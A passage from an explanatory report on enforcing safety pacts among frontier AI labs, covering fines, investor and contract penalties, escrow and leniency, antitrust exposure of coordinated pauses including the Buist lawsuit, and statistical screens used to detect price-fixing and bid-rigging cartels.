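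The EU's AI Act has much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain in the example. The lab would therefore still profit even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

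The table shows how large a gain each fine could deter if the chance of discovery were 20%.

| Fine | Maximum for a lab with $50 billion in revenue | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act, a repeat violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| EU cartel fine, for comparison | $5 billion | $1 billion |

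The last column also shows roughly what amnesty would be worth to a lab whose breach had already ended. For one violation in California, that is $200,000, which might not cover the legal fees for preparing the confession.

Secretly shortening a waiting period would not in itself break the AI Act, which does not oblige labs to keep promises to one another. But the Commission could fine a lab that tried to hide the breach by giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or by refusing access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate. The Commission must also take account of commitments made in the Act's codes of practice when it sets a fine, so pact duties written into a code would carry some legal weight. The Commission has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to a formal investigation by 6 December, according to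 Stanciuc.

### Penalties for misleading the public and investors

A lab that secretly breaks a pact must also pretend to keep it, and many laws punish that deception even where no law punishes the breach. As PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains, California forbids large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation.

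The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It usually obtains an order for a first offence and a fine only if the company breaks that order. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion, half the amount the example requires, for breaking a 2012 order on users' privacy. A lab that had settled over one broken safety promise would therefore risk a large fine if it broke another.

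Investors may be a bigger threat. In the United States, people who bought a company's shares at a price inflated by false statements can sue for their losses. Five of the six signatories of the Accord are now listed companies or, like Google, belong to one. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. OpenAI is the exception, though its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

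Suppose a lab worth $1.75 trillion falsely tells investors that it is keeping a pact. If people who believe this buy a tenth of its shares and pay 2% too much, they lose $3.5 billion, though such cases usually settle for a fraction of what investors claim.

Investors can sue only if they lose money. Global markets dipped when the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slowdown in September (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*), so shareholders who learned that their lab had secretly trained a better model during a pause might welcome the news. The share price would probably fall only if they also expected fines, lost customers or a government order to withdraw the model, so investor lawsuits would add to other penalties more than they would replace them. The company's statement must also be specific enough to be false. The Accord's companies "aim to" hold a board committee meeting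 by the end of January, and it would be hard to prove that a company never intended to hold one.

Prison could still be a penalty for lying. Wilfully deceiving investors is a federal crime in the United States, and so is knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about a matter it handles. Prosecutors there use this approach against polluting ships, bringing charges over the false record book rather than the dumping. If a pact required a named executive at each member to certify its compliance to a government agency, that executive would risk prison for lying, although breaking the pact would still not be a crime. Asking for a specific fact, such as the date on which engineers first used a new model, would also avoid most of the difficulty of defining the offence.

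The Accord doesn't currently work this way, because its outside auditors report to the companies' own boards. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). His proposal would make deceiving an auditor much riskier for a lab's managers.

### Penalties in the pact itself

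Of these sanctions, only contractual penalties would apply to the breach itself, even if the lab had not lied or broken any law. No contract with such penalties among the labs is publicly known.

Ordinary contract damages would work poorly. A rival would have to prove how much it lost because another lab started training two weeks early, and no court could calculate that with much confidence. The labs could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. A clause requiring $10 billion for an 11-day breach might well fail, and the case would take years.

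Escrow avoids some of this. Each lab would deposit money with an independent third party when it joined, and the third party would release it according to the auditor's findings. The monitor wouldn't have to collect from a lab that refused to pay, although the lab could still challenge the forfeit in court. If raising money costs a lab six percentage points more than the deposit earns, locking up $10 billion would cost it $600 million a year. A lab that had just raised $81.3 billion could bear this serious cost, but a smaller lab could not, so the deposits would have to vary with size.

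Escrow also lets the monitor offer leniency by keeping less of the deposit when a lab confesses. Suppose a lab deposits $12 billion, gains $2 billion from a breach, and has a 20% chance of being caught and losing the whole deposit. Once the lab has finished its breach, staying silent costs it $2.4 billion on average. If the monitor keeps only $2.3 billion from a lab that confesses, the lab does better to confess, but it still ends up $0.3 billion worse off than if it had kept the pact.

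Forfeited money could pay for safety research or whistleblower rewards. It should not go to the other labs, because they would then profit from accusing one another.

The pact could also set its penalty as a delay. If Anthropic had a pact with its rivals and secretly cut its 14-day waiting period to three days, it would gain 11 days. With a 20% chance of discovery, the condition requires a delay of more than 55 days, if each day is worth the same to the lab. Setting a delay doesn't require an estimate of what a lead is worth in dollars, and a rich lab loses as much time as a poor one. But somebody has to check that the lab stops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal duty that would fit this kind of penalty. Companies would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it for AI research, and the government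 could lengthen the wait for a lab that cheated. Auditors would need to see which of a lab's models were being used for research.

### Government contracts and export controls

The US government has already imposed heavier sanctions on a lab than any of these fines, though not for breaking a safety promise. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The episode shows that a government can use its contracts to punish a lab, but also that it may do so because the lab kept a limit on its models, which is the opposite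 of what a pact needs.

Export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, proved more powerful. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

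If an order like this stopped all sales at a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, the lab would lose about $2.5 billion in 18 days and $10 billion in 73 days. The June order covered only two models, so it cost Anthropic less. Still, a suspension of sales is one of the few existing sanctions that could be as large as the example requires.

The government's export-control power would make a poor basis for leniency as it stands. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power. A lab that doesn't know what triggers the penalty cannot work out whether confessing would reduce it, and might reasonably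 fear that confessing would cause the shutdown.

The order may not have been lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer rules to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the export regulations as a strained fit, partly because the answers a foreign user might one day get from a model do not exist yet. The government could have tried to classify the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the relevant category. Congress could settle these doubts by passing a law that defines an offence and makes a suspension of sales the penalty. A monitor could then offer a shorter suspension, or none, to a lab that confessed.

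### Would reputation be enough?

Some people think labs don't need any of this. Self-regulation has worked in many industries, as Olson notes, and labs can make public pledges immediately, without legislation. Labs also depend on researchers who could work elsewhere. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and set off an industry-wide argument about the speed of development. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argues that existing law would punish companies that neglected security.

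The arithmetic gives this view some support. For a lab worth $1.75 trillion, a 0.6% fall in value is about $10.5 billion, which is enough to satisfy the deterrence condition in the example and far more than any fine now available. If being caught cheating cost a listed lab even that much, the size of the legal penalties would hardly matter.

But a lab loses its reputation only if somebody finds out, so the same 20% applies. It is also unclear whether the value would fall, given how markets greeted the idea of a slowdown. The labs may also have limited public trust to lose. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published in September, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm, according to The News International. Safety advocates object that the laws Sacks relies on apply only after the damage is done. The technology industry's record of self-regulation is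 mixed, and Olson's chief example is Meta's Oversight Board, which he calls largely toothless.

OpenAI's experience is a small test of reputational penalties. In 2024, insiders revealed that the company had given its safety team far less computing power than it had promised. The company received some bad press and is now preparing to sell shares to the public. The penalty was evidently bearable, but one case can't show that reputation never matters, and a promise to one's own staff is different from a pact with rivals.

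A monitor also cannot waive the damage to a lab's reputation. Suppose exposure would cost a lab $10 billion in lost customers and share value. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $2 billion. A public confession would cost the full $10 billion unless customers and investors gave the lab credit for owning up, and they would have to forgive at least four-fifths of the loss for confession to cost no more than silence. The monitor could keep the confession confidential, but a listed company may have to tell its investors about anything that serious. A pact that relied on reputation alone might deter some breaches, but it would give a lab that had already committed one a strong reason to keep quiet.

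## Could leniency be turned against the safety pact itself?

The monitor of a safety pact would have to create a leniency scheme, but the United States already has one for companies that report secret agreements with their rivals. A safety pact is also an agreement among rivals. If the pact is illegal, a member might do better to report it to the Antitrust Division than to report its own breach to the monitor.

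### When is an agreement to slow down illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, because they have much the same effect as price-fixing. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread rises even if they never discuss prices.

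On paper, a coordinated pause looks much like a cartel, since rivals promise one another to hold back their products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see the pause as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. The labs would then lose without a chance to show that the paused models were dangerous.

They might lose under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule in its ethics code that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Courts applying the rule of reason ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not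 whether competition is good for that industry, because Congress has already decided that it is. A lab that defended a pause by saying that competition makes everyone skimp on safety would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

The labs would have some replies. Felstead suggests that a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. The labs could also point out that the engineers' rule covered every project, dangerous or not, and argue that a shared safety standard helps competition because customers buy more of a product they trust. None of these arguments is certain to work, and a lab's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled.

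### Why a good pause is easy to prove

A Section 1 case requires an agreement. If two labs stop training in the same week, each for its own reasons, neither has broken the law, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that they had planned it together.

Suppose that, to be sure of each other, the labs sign a commitment to pause, promise to notify each other when a model fails a test, let an auditor verify that work has stopped, and agree on penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. Cartel investigators hope to find this kind of paperwork, and the labs would have to write it for the pact to work.

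The legal risk therefore rises with the strength of the pact. Felstead considers the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe, and sees little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing but much more in a formal agreement among the labs. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period raises little concern because Anthropic adopted it alone.

It can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. OpenAI's charter contains a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that a promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. Assisting the project would presumably need the other company's consent, and so involve an agreement. The clause is so vague that OpenAI may never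 act on it.

Doubt about legality also weakens a pact's penalties, even if no authority ever investigates. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if doing so would itself carry out an illegal restraint of trade. A lab caught cheating could therefore demand its deposit back by attacking the pact. A penalty *S* had to exceed *G*/*p* to deter a breach that gains *G* and has a chance *p* of discovery. If there is also a chance *u* that a court would strike the pact down, the condition becomes

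*S* > *G* / (*p*(1 − *u*))

If a breach would gain $2 billion and has a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter it, or $20 billion if there is an even chance that the pact is legal.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide and are asking for treble damages (three times the loss), an injunction and a jury trial.

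According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, every fact in the complaint comes from a named executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other chief executives accepted by endorsing it.

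The plaintiffs also rely on the order of events. Amodei wrote that the labs would need a government waiver for some of their conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

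The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety worries are fake. If the per se rule applies, they do not need to, because a sincere motive is no defence. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies, and someone very worried about AI could agree with him.

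The plaintiffs' case looks weakest on whether the companies agreed to anything. Four executives endorsed going slower, but none said how much slower or by when. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, which means comparing today's chatbots with the ones that unrestrained competition would have produced. The weeks of private work that Lehane mentioned may matter more than the posts, because the companies would probably have to hand over records of it if the case went far enough. No ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026.

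### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators had been working on the problem before his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the Buist plaintiffs sued.

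In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had gone further and approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had made a similar complaint on 15 September. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulations would keep newcomers out and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, more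 bluntly call the exemption a ruse, though they too want some structure for safety talks in the meantime.

There are good reasons to suspect that labs might agree to slow down for profit rather than safety. An agreed slowdown would let the leading labs spend less on chips and researchers while keeping their places, and for months outsiders would be unable to tell which motive was behind it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. But these objections apply much more strongly to a broad exemption for slowing down than to a narrow waiver that lets labs warn each other about a dangerous capability, which would do little to protect anyone's market share.

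One argument for a waiver is that antitrust risk may deter labs even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation, a point made in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a longer paper by Felstead. A lab might win in court, but only after years of litigation. Customers could claim treble damages, and state attorneys general could sue regardless of the federal government's view. Felstead notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. Congress has made a similar exception before, in a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

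Others think the present law is enough. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. They doubted that Congress could write a good exemption, and one expert worried that its rules would soon be out of date. Another thought an ordinary standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with the safety problems.

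This view is persuasive for joint testing, shared research and reports of accidents, which the rule of reason handles fairly well, but much less so for a pause. One of the Chamber's own contributors warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids the agencies to weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for the labs either, and would allow only a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from being used to hide ordinary collusion.

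### What would a lab gain by reporting the pact?

American leniency protects companies and their staff from criminal charges. A breach of Section 1 can be a crime, but prosecutors generally save criminal charges for clear offences such as secret price-fixing and bid-rigging, and bring civil cases where the law is unsettled. The law on safety pauses is very unsettled, so a lab that confessed to joining a public pause would be seeking protection from charges that prosecutors would probably never bring.

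A company that reported the pact would also have trouble qualifying for leniency. The best terms go to a company that reports an agreement the Division has not yet heard of, and the Division has presumably heard of a public pact. A company that clearly started the agreement cannot qualify at all, which would rule out Anthropic if the Buist plaintiffs are right that Amodei's essay was the offer. European leniency doesn't depend on a crime, but it is for cartels that their members have at least partly concealed, so a fully public pact would not qualify there either.

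The two-firm example shows how weak the temptation to report is. Suppose two labs each value a public pause at 30, and a criminal conviction would cost 100. Their lawyers put the chance of a conviction at 1% if both stay silent and at 5% if either reports the pause. Reporting would also end the pause. If both stay silent, each gains 29 on average. A lab that stays silent while the other reports loses 5 on average, and if both report, each loses 2.5. Reporting is the better choice only for a lab that is more than 92% sure that the other will report, compared with 29% in the cartel example.

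Secret side terms would change this. If the labs also agreed privately, during a public six-month pause, not to cut subscription prices or hire each other's researchers, the pause might be defensible, but the private terms would be the kind of offence leniency is meant for. Each lab could then provide evidence to convict the others, and the numbers would return to those of an ordinary cartel.

Lawsuits would add to the pressure. If four labs of equal size secretly held up subscription prices and cost their customers $400 million, treble damages would be $1.2 billion, and American courts could make any one lab pay all of it. A lab that had earned leniency would owe only for the harm from its own sales, $100 million. Employees might report first, since the Antitrust Division's rewards programme pays them for reporting the same kind of crime.

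Side terms could also protect a lab that was breaking the pact. If Lab A discovers that Lab B has kept training through the pause, it would normally want to tell the auditor. But if the two labs have also agreed on prices, Lab B can threaten to report that agreement to the Division, and Lab A may then decide not to report the breach. The pact would lose reports from rival labs, which are among the few ways of catching a lab that cheats alone.

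When tests show that a model could help someone make biological weapons, its developer should warn the other labs without publishing the details. But a private message telling competitors that a product is on hold would look to an investigator much like a cartel sharing business plans. The labs could reduce the risk of suspicion by leaving out release dates and prices, and by sending the warnings through an auditor or government agency that keeps a copy.

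### What would make a pact safer?

A law that required the pause would remove most of the danger. Felstead argues that if a statute required labs to stop work when a model crossed a certain threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. No member could then report the pause as a crime, and a lab that cheated could not escape the penalty by calling the pact illegal. Private commitments beyond the statute would remain as risky as before. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term. When the labs' chief executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

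Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption may not extend to guidance. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidelines. A former FTC general counsel, writing for the Mercatus Center, called this step "timely and welcome". Several respondents asked for protection for safety work among AI labs. New guidelines could set out when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

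Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which companies describe a plan and the Department states whether it intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would almost end the threat from leniency, because the Division would already know the terms a member might report. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and speed would matter a great deal to a lab with a dangerous model.

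Neither guidelines nor a review letter would bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so a case like Buist could still proceed. Only Congress could limit those suits. An existing law on joint research already ensures that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, as a pause does. Felstead proposes extending the law to restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided they are transparent, temporary and open to review. In the pricing example, limiting damages to the actual loss would cut them from $1.2 billion to $400 million, though no sensible version of the law would cover price-fixing. For an honest pause, that limit might reduce the risk enough for a lab's lawyers to accept it.

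The remaining option needs nobody's permission: each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, without promising anything to the other labs. Alaga and Schuett prefer this version of coordinated pausing. Felstead finds it more defensible than a direct agreement but not legally safe, because one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each separately accepted a cinema chain's terms, knowing that the chain had made the same demands of the others.

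The labs could weaken that link by agreeing that a lab would have to pause only if it failed its own test. The auditor would still apply the same standard to every lab, and each contract would look much like an ordinary safety inspection contract. But if one lab's model proved dangerous, the others could keep building very similar models until their own failed the test.

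## How do screens of prices and bids find cartels, and how reliable are they?

A screen needs only data, whereas leniency, rewards and complaints all depend on somebody coming forward. Screens can also push cartel members towards confessing by raising the chance of detection, as in the two-firm example.

### Likely places and actual traces

Structural screens look for markets where a cartel would be easy to run, with few sellers, high barriers to newcomers, a standard product and steady demand. Behavioural screens look for traces a working cartel leaves in prices, bids or market shares.

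Structural screens flag concentrated industries whether or not the firms in them collude, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). They are more useful for deciding where to look than for showing that firms have colluded. Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, uses one to identify supply markets prone to cartels, and requires its suppliers in those markets to run antitrust compliance programmes.

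Designing a behavioural screen requires some idea of what signs collusion leaves. These may be patterns seen in past cartels, such as unusually similar bids; sudden price jumps that costs don't explain; or conduct that makes no sense for competing firms.

### Prices that barely move

Cartel prices often vary less than competitive ones because members must agree on each change, which takes effort and risks exposure. A cartel may also avoid passing on cost changes in full so that its customers don't become suspicious.

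Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, measured this effect in the prices of frozen perch sold to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia. The suppliers rigged their bids until 1988, when reports of an investigation broke up the cartel. The average price then fell 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound. The standard deviation, which measures how far prices typically lie from their average, rose from 7.8 cents to 28.3 cents.

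The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it can be used to compare how much the prices of cheap and expensive goods vary. For the price of frozen perch, it rose from 2.2% to 9.5%. The standard deviation of that price rose by 263%, while the standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52%.

Abrantes-Metz and her colleagues then looked for a cartel nobody had reported. They searched the prices at 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002 for groups of neighbouring stations with high prices that varied little, and found none. The highest coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas in the perch case it had more than quadrupled.

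Either the stations were competing or the screen missed a cartel, and the data cannot show which. The study had only one known cartel and no market known to be free of collusion, so it could not estimate the screen's hit rate (the share of real cartels it catches) or its false-alarm rate (how often it flags innocent firms). Abrantes-Metz and colleagues doubted whether screening was a good use of scarce enforcement resources. They noted that a Justice Department unit set up in the 1970s to investigate identical bids for government contracts uncovered no conspiracies in six years.

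### Bids that lie too close together

Public tenders suit screening better, because each one produces several prices for the same job. Suppose five firms bid for a road contract, first in competition and then as a cartel. The bids are invented and are in thousands of Swiss francs.

| | Competing firms | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 450, 470, 500, 530, 550 | 550, 570, 575, 580, 585 |
| Average bid | 500 | 572 |
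| Standard deviation | 41.2 | 13.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of the four losing bids | 35 | 6.5 |
| Relative distance | 0.57 | 3.1 |

The competing bids lie 50, 30, 0, 30 and 50 from their average of 500. The squares of these distances add up to 6,800. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of bids, gives 1,700, whose square root is 41.2. Dividing that by 500 gives a coefficient of variation of 8.2%. The same steps give 2.4% for the cartel's bids.

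The last row uses a second trace. A cartel's chosen winner must win clearly, because a buyer that also weighs quality might otherwise pick someone else. Witnesses in Swiss cases have said that the winner usually bid 3% to 5% below the next firm. The losers submit cover bids, which they intend to lose, and these tend to bunch together because no firm wants to look overpriced. The relative distance compares the two:

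relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

The gap between the two lowest bids is about half the typical spread of the losing bids when the firms compete, and three times that spread when they collude. The gap itself is 20 in both tenders, so on its own it would not distinguish collusion from competition.

Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, applied both measures to road building in a Swiss canton where they had no prior information about a cartel. Imhof and Karagök worked for the Swiss Competition Commission, which wanted to depend less on informants. The study used bids from 138 firms for 282 contracts from 2004 to 2010. Neither measure pointed to a period of collusion in the canton as a whole, which was unsurprising because a cartel of a few firms in one district would barely affect the overall figures.

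So they looked at individual contracts, using thresholds based on cartels the Commission had already caught. In the canton of Ticino, where a cartel had rigged every tender, the coefficient of variation averaged 3% during the cartel and 9.8% after it. In Aargau, where a looser cartel had rigged only some contracts, the average for the rigged contracts was 6%. They therefore flagged any contract with a coefficient of variation of 6% or less and a relative distance above 1, which gave 80 contracts, or 28% of the total.

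Only 17 of the 138 firms had bid on at least a tenth of the flagged contracts. Stricter thresholds cut the number of flagged contracts to 38 but left the same 17 firms. Imhof and colleagues then counted how often each pair of firms had bid on the same flagged contracts and where the work was. This picked out a group of six firms that regularly bid against one another in a single region and won nearly all of the 21 flagged contracts there. They also seemed to take turns winning, since wins and apparent cover bids between pairs of firms were roughly in balance.

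The Commission opened an investigation in 2013, searched the firms' premises and found proof of collusion. In 2016 it fined eight firms, four of which appealed. According to the Swiss contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), the Commission found that every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The screen missed two members of the cartel, one because it had never bid on a contract in the data and the other because it had bid too rarely to stand out.

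That is a hit rate of six firms in eight, with no false alarms among the firms that the Commission investigated. But the published accounts leave open whether the other 11 of the 17 firms had colluded with anyone, and whether the flagged contracts elsewhere in the canton were honest.

### Learning from past cartels

A threshold such as 6% is partly a matter of judgement. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, used algorithms to weight and combine the measures. Their data covered 584 Swiss road-building tenders. Four known cartels had rigged 299 of them, and the other 285 were held after the cartels had collapsed or the Commission had begun to investigate.

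For each tender, Huber and Imhof calculated ten measures, including the coefficient of variation, the relative distance and the number of bidders. They then estimated the probability that the tender was rigged, and flagged it if the probability was 50% or more. They did this separately with the lasso, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and with an ensemble that averaged the results of decision trees and neural networks. They trained both methods on a random three-quarters of the tenders, tested them on the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times.

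Both methods classified 84% of the tenders correctly. The lasso caught 86% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive ones. The ensemble caught 83% and wrongly flagged 15%. Raising the threshold for a flag to 70% cut false alarms to about 10%, but the algorithms then missed about 30% of rigged tenders. At 80% they missed 40% to 45%.

An authority wouldn't act on one flagged tender. Huber and Imhof suggest opening an investigation if the screen flags more than half the tenders in a period, and looking further if it flags 20% to 50%. Suppose ten honest tenders each have a 15% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the screen has only about a 1% chance of flagging at least half of them. But the errors may not be independent, because if all the local builders buy asphalt from the same plant, their honest bids could be close together every time.

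Several features of the data probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, and about half of all the tenders were rigged, which is unlikely in a typical market. Huber and Imhof also knew which tenders were rigged. When they deliberately mislabelled 15% of the tenders, accuracy fell to about 73%. The competitive tenders came from firms that had just seen a cartel collapse or an investigation begin, and these firms may have bid more fiercely than honest firms normally do.

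A harder test was to train the algorithms on three cartels and try them on the fourth. The ensemble caught 97% of the rigged tenders but wrongly flagged 25% of the competitive ones. A method can evidently detect a cartel it was not trained on, at least in the same industry and country, but its error rates may change substantially.

### Outsiders and disguises

One honest bidder can hide a cartel from these screens. Suppose a sixth firm, which knows nothing of the cartel in the example, bids 640. The cartel still wins at 550, but the coefficient of variation rises from 2.4% to 5.2% and the relative distance falls from 3.1 to 0.7. The contract no longer meets both of the Swiss thresholds. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, deal with this by calculating the measures for smaller groups of bids within each tender, so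 that some groups contain only cartel bids.

A cartel that knows about the screen could also spread out its cover bids. If the five members bid 550, 570, 600, 640 and 680, the coefficient of variation is 8.7% and the relative distance is 0.4, so the tender looks competitive. Spreading the bids has little downside for the cartel, although the firm bidding 680 may look expensive to a buyer it hopes to supply later.

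Many authorities keep their screens secret for this reason. The Swiss published theirs because they judged that deterrence mattered more than secrecy. They argue that evading a screen takes closer coordination, which may leave more evidence, and that an informant can still expose a cartel that the screen misses. Their 2022 account doesn't show that publication deterred anyone, which would be hard to prove.

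A cartel exists to raise the price, so the high price itself is much harder to disguise. In the example, the buyer pays 550 for work that competing firms would have done for 450. To detect this overcharge, an authority has to know the competitive price, perhaps from a comparable market. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe an unusually stark case from the 1980s, when organised crime ran a club in New York City that rigged concrete contracts worth more than $2 million, and concrete there cost 70% more than in other American cities.

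### Cases that began with a pattern

The best-known screen comes from Christie and Schultz's 1994 paper, *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* Dealers on NASDAQ, an American stock market, quoted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it, and kept the difference. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, including Apple's, Christie and Schultz found almost no quotes ending in an odd eighth. Dealers would quote $10 and $10¼, for instance, but not $10⅛.

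This kept the difference at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would have lost at least $250 instead of a possible $125. Christie and Schultz tested other explanations, such as how heavily each share traded, but none accounted for the pattern.

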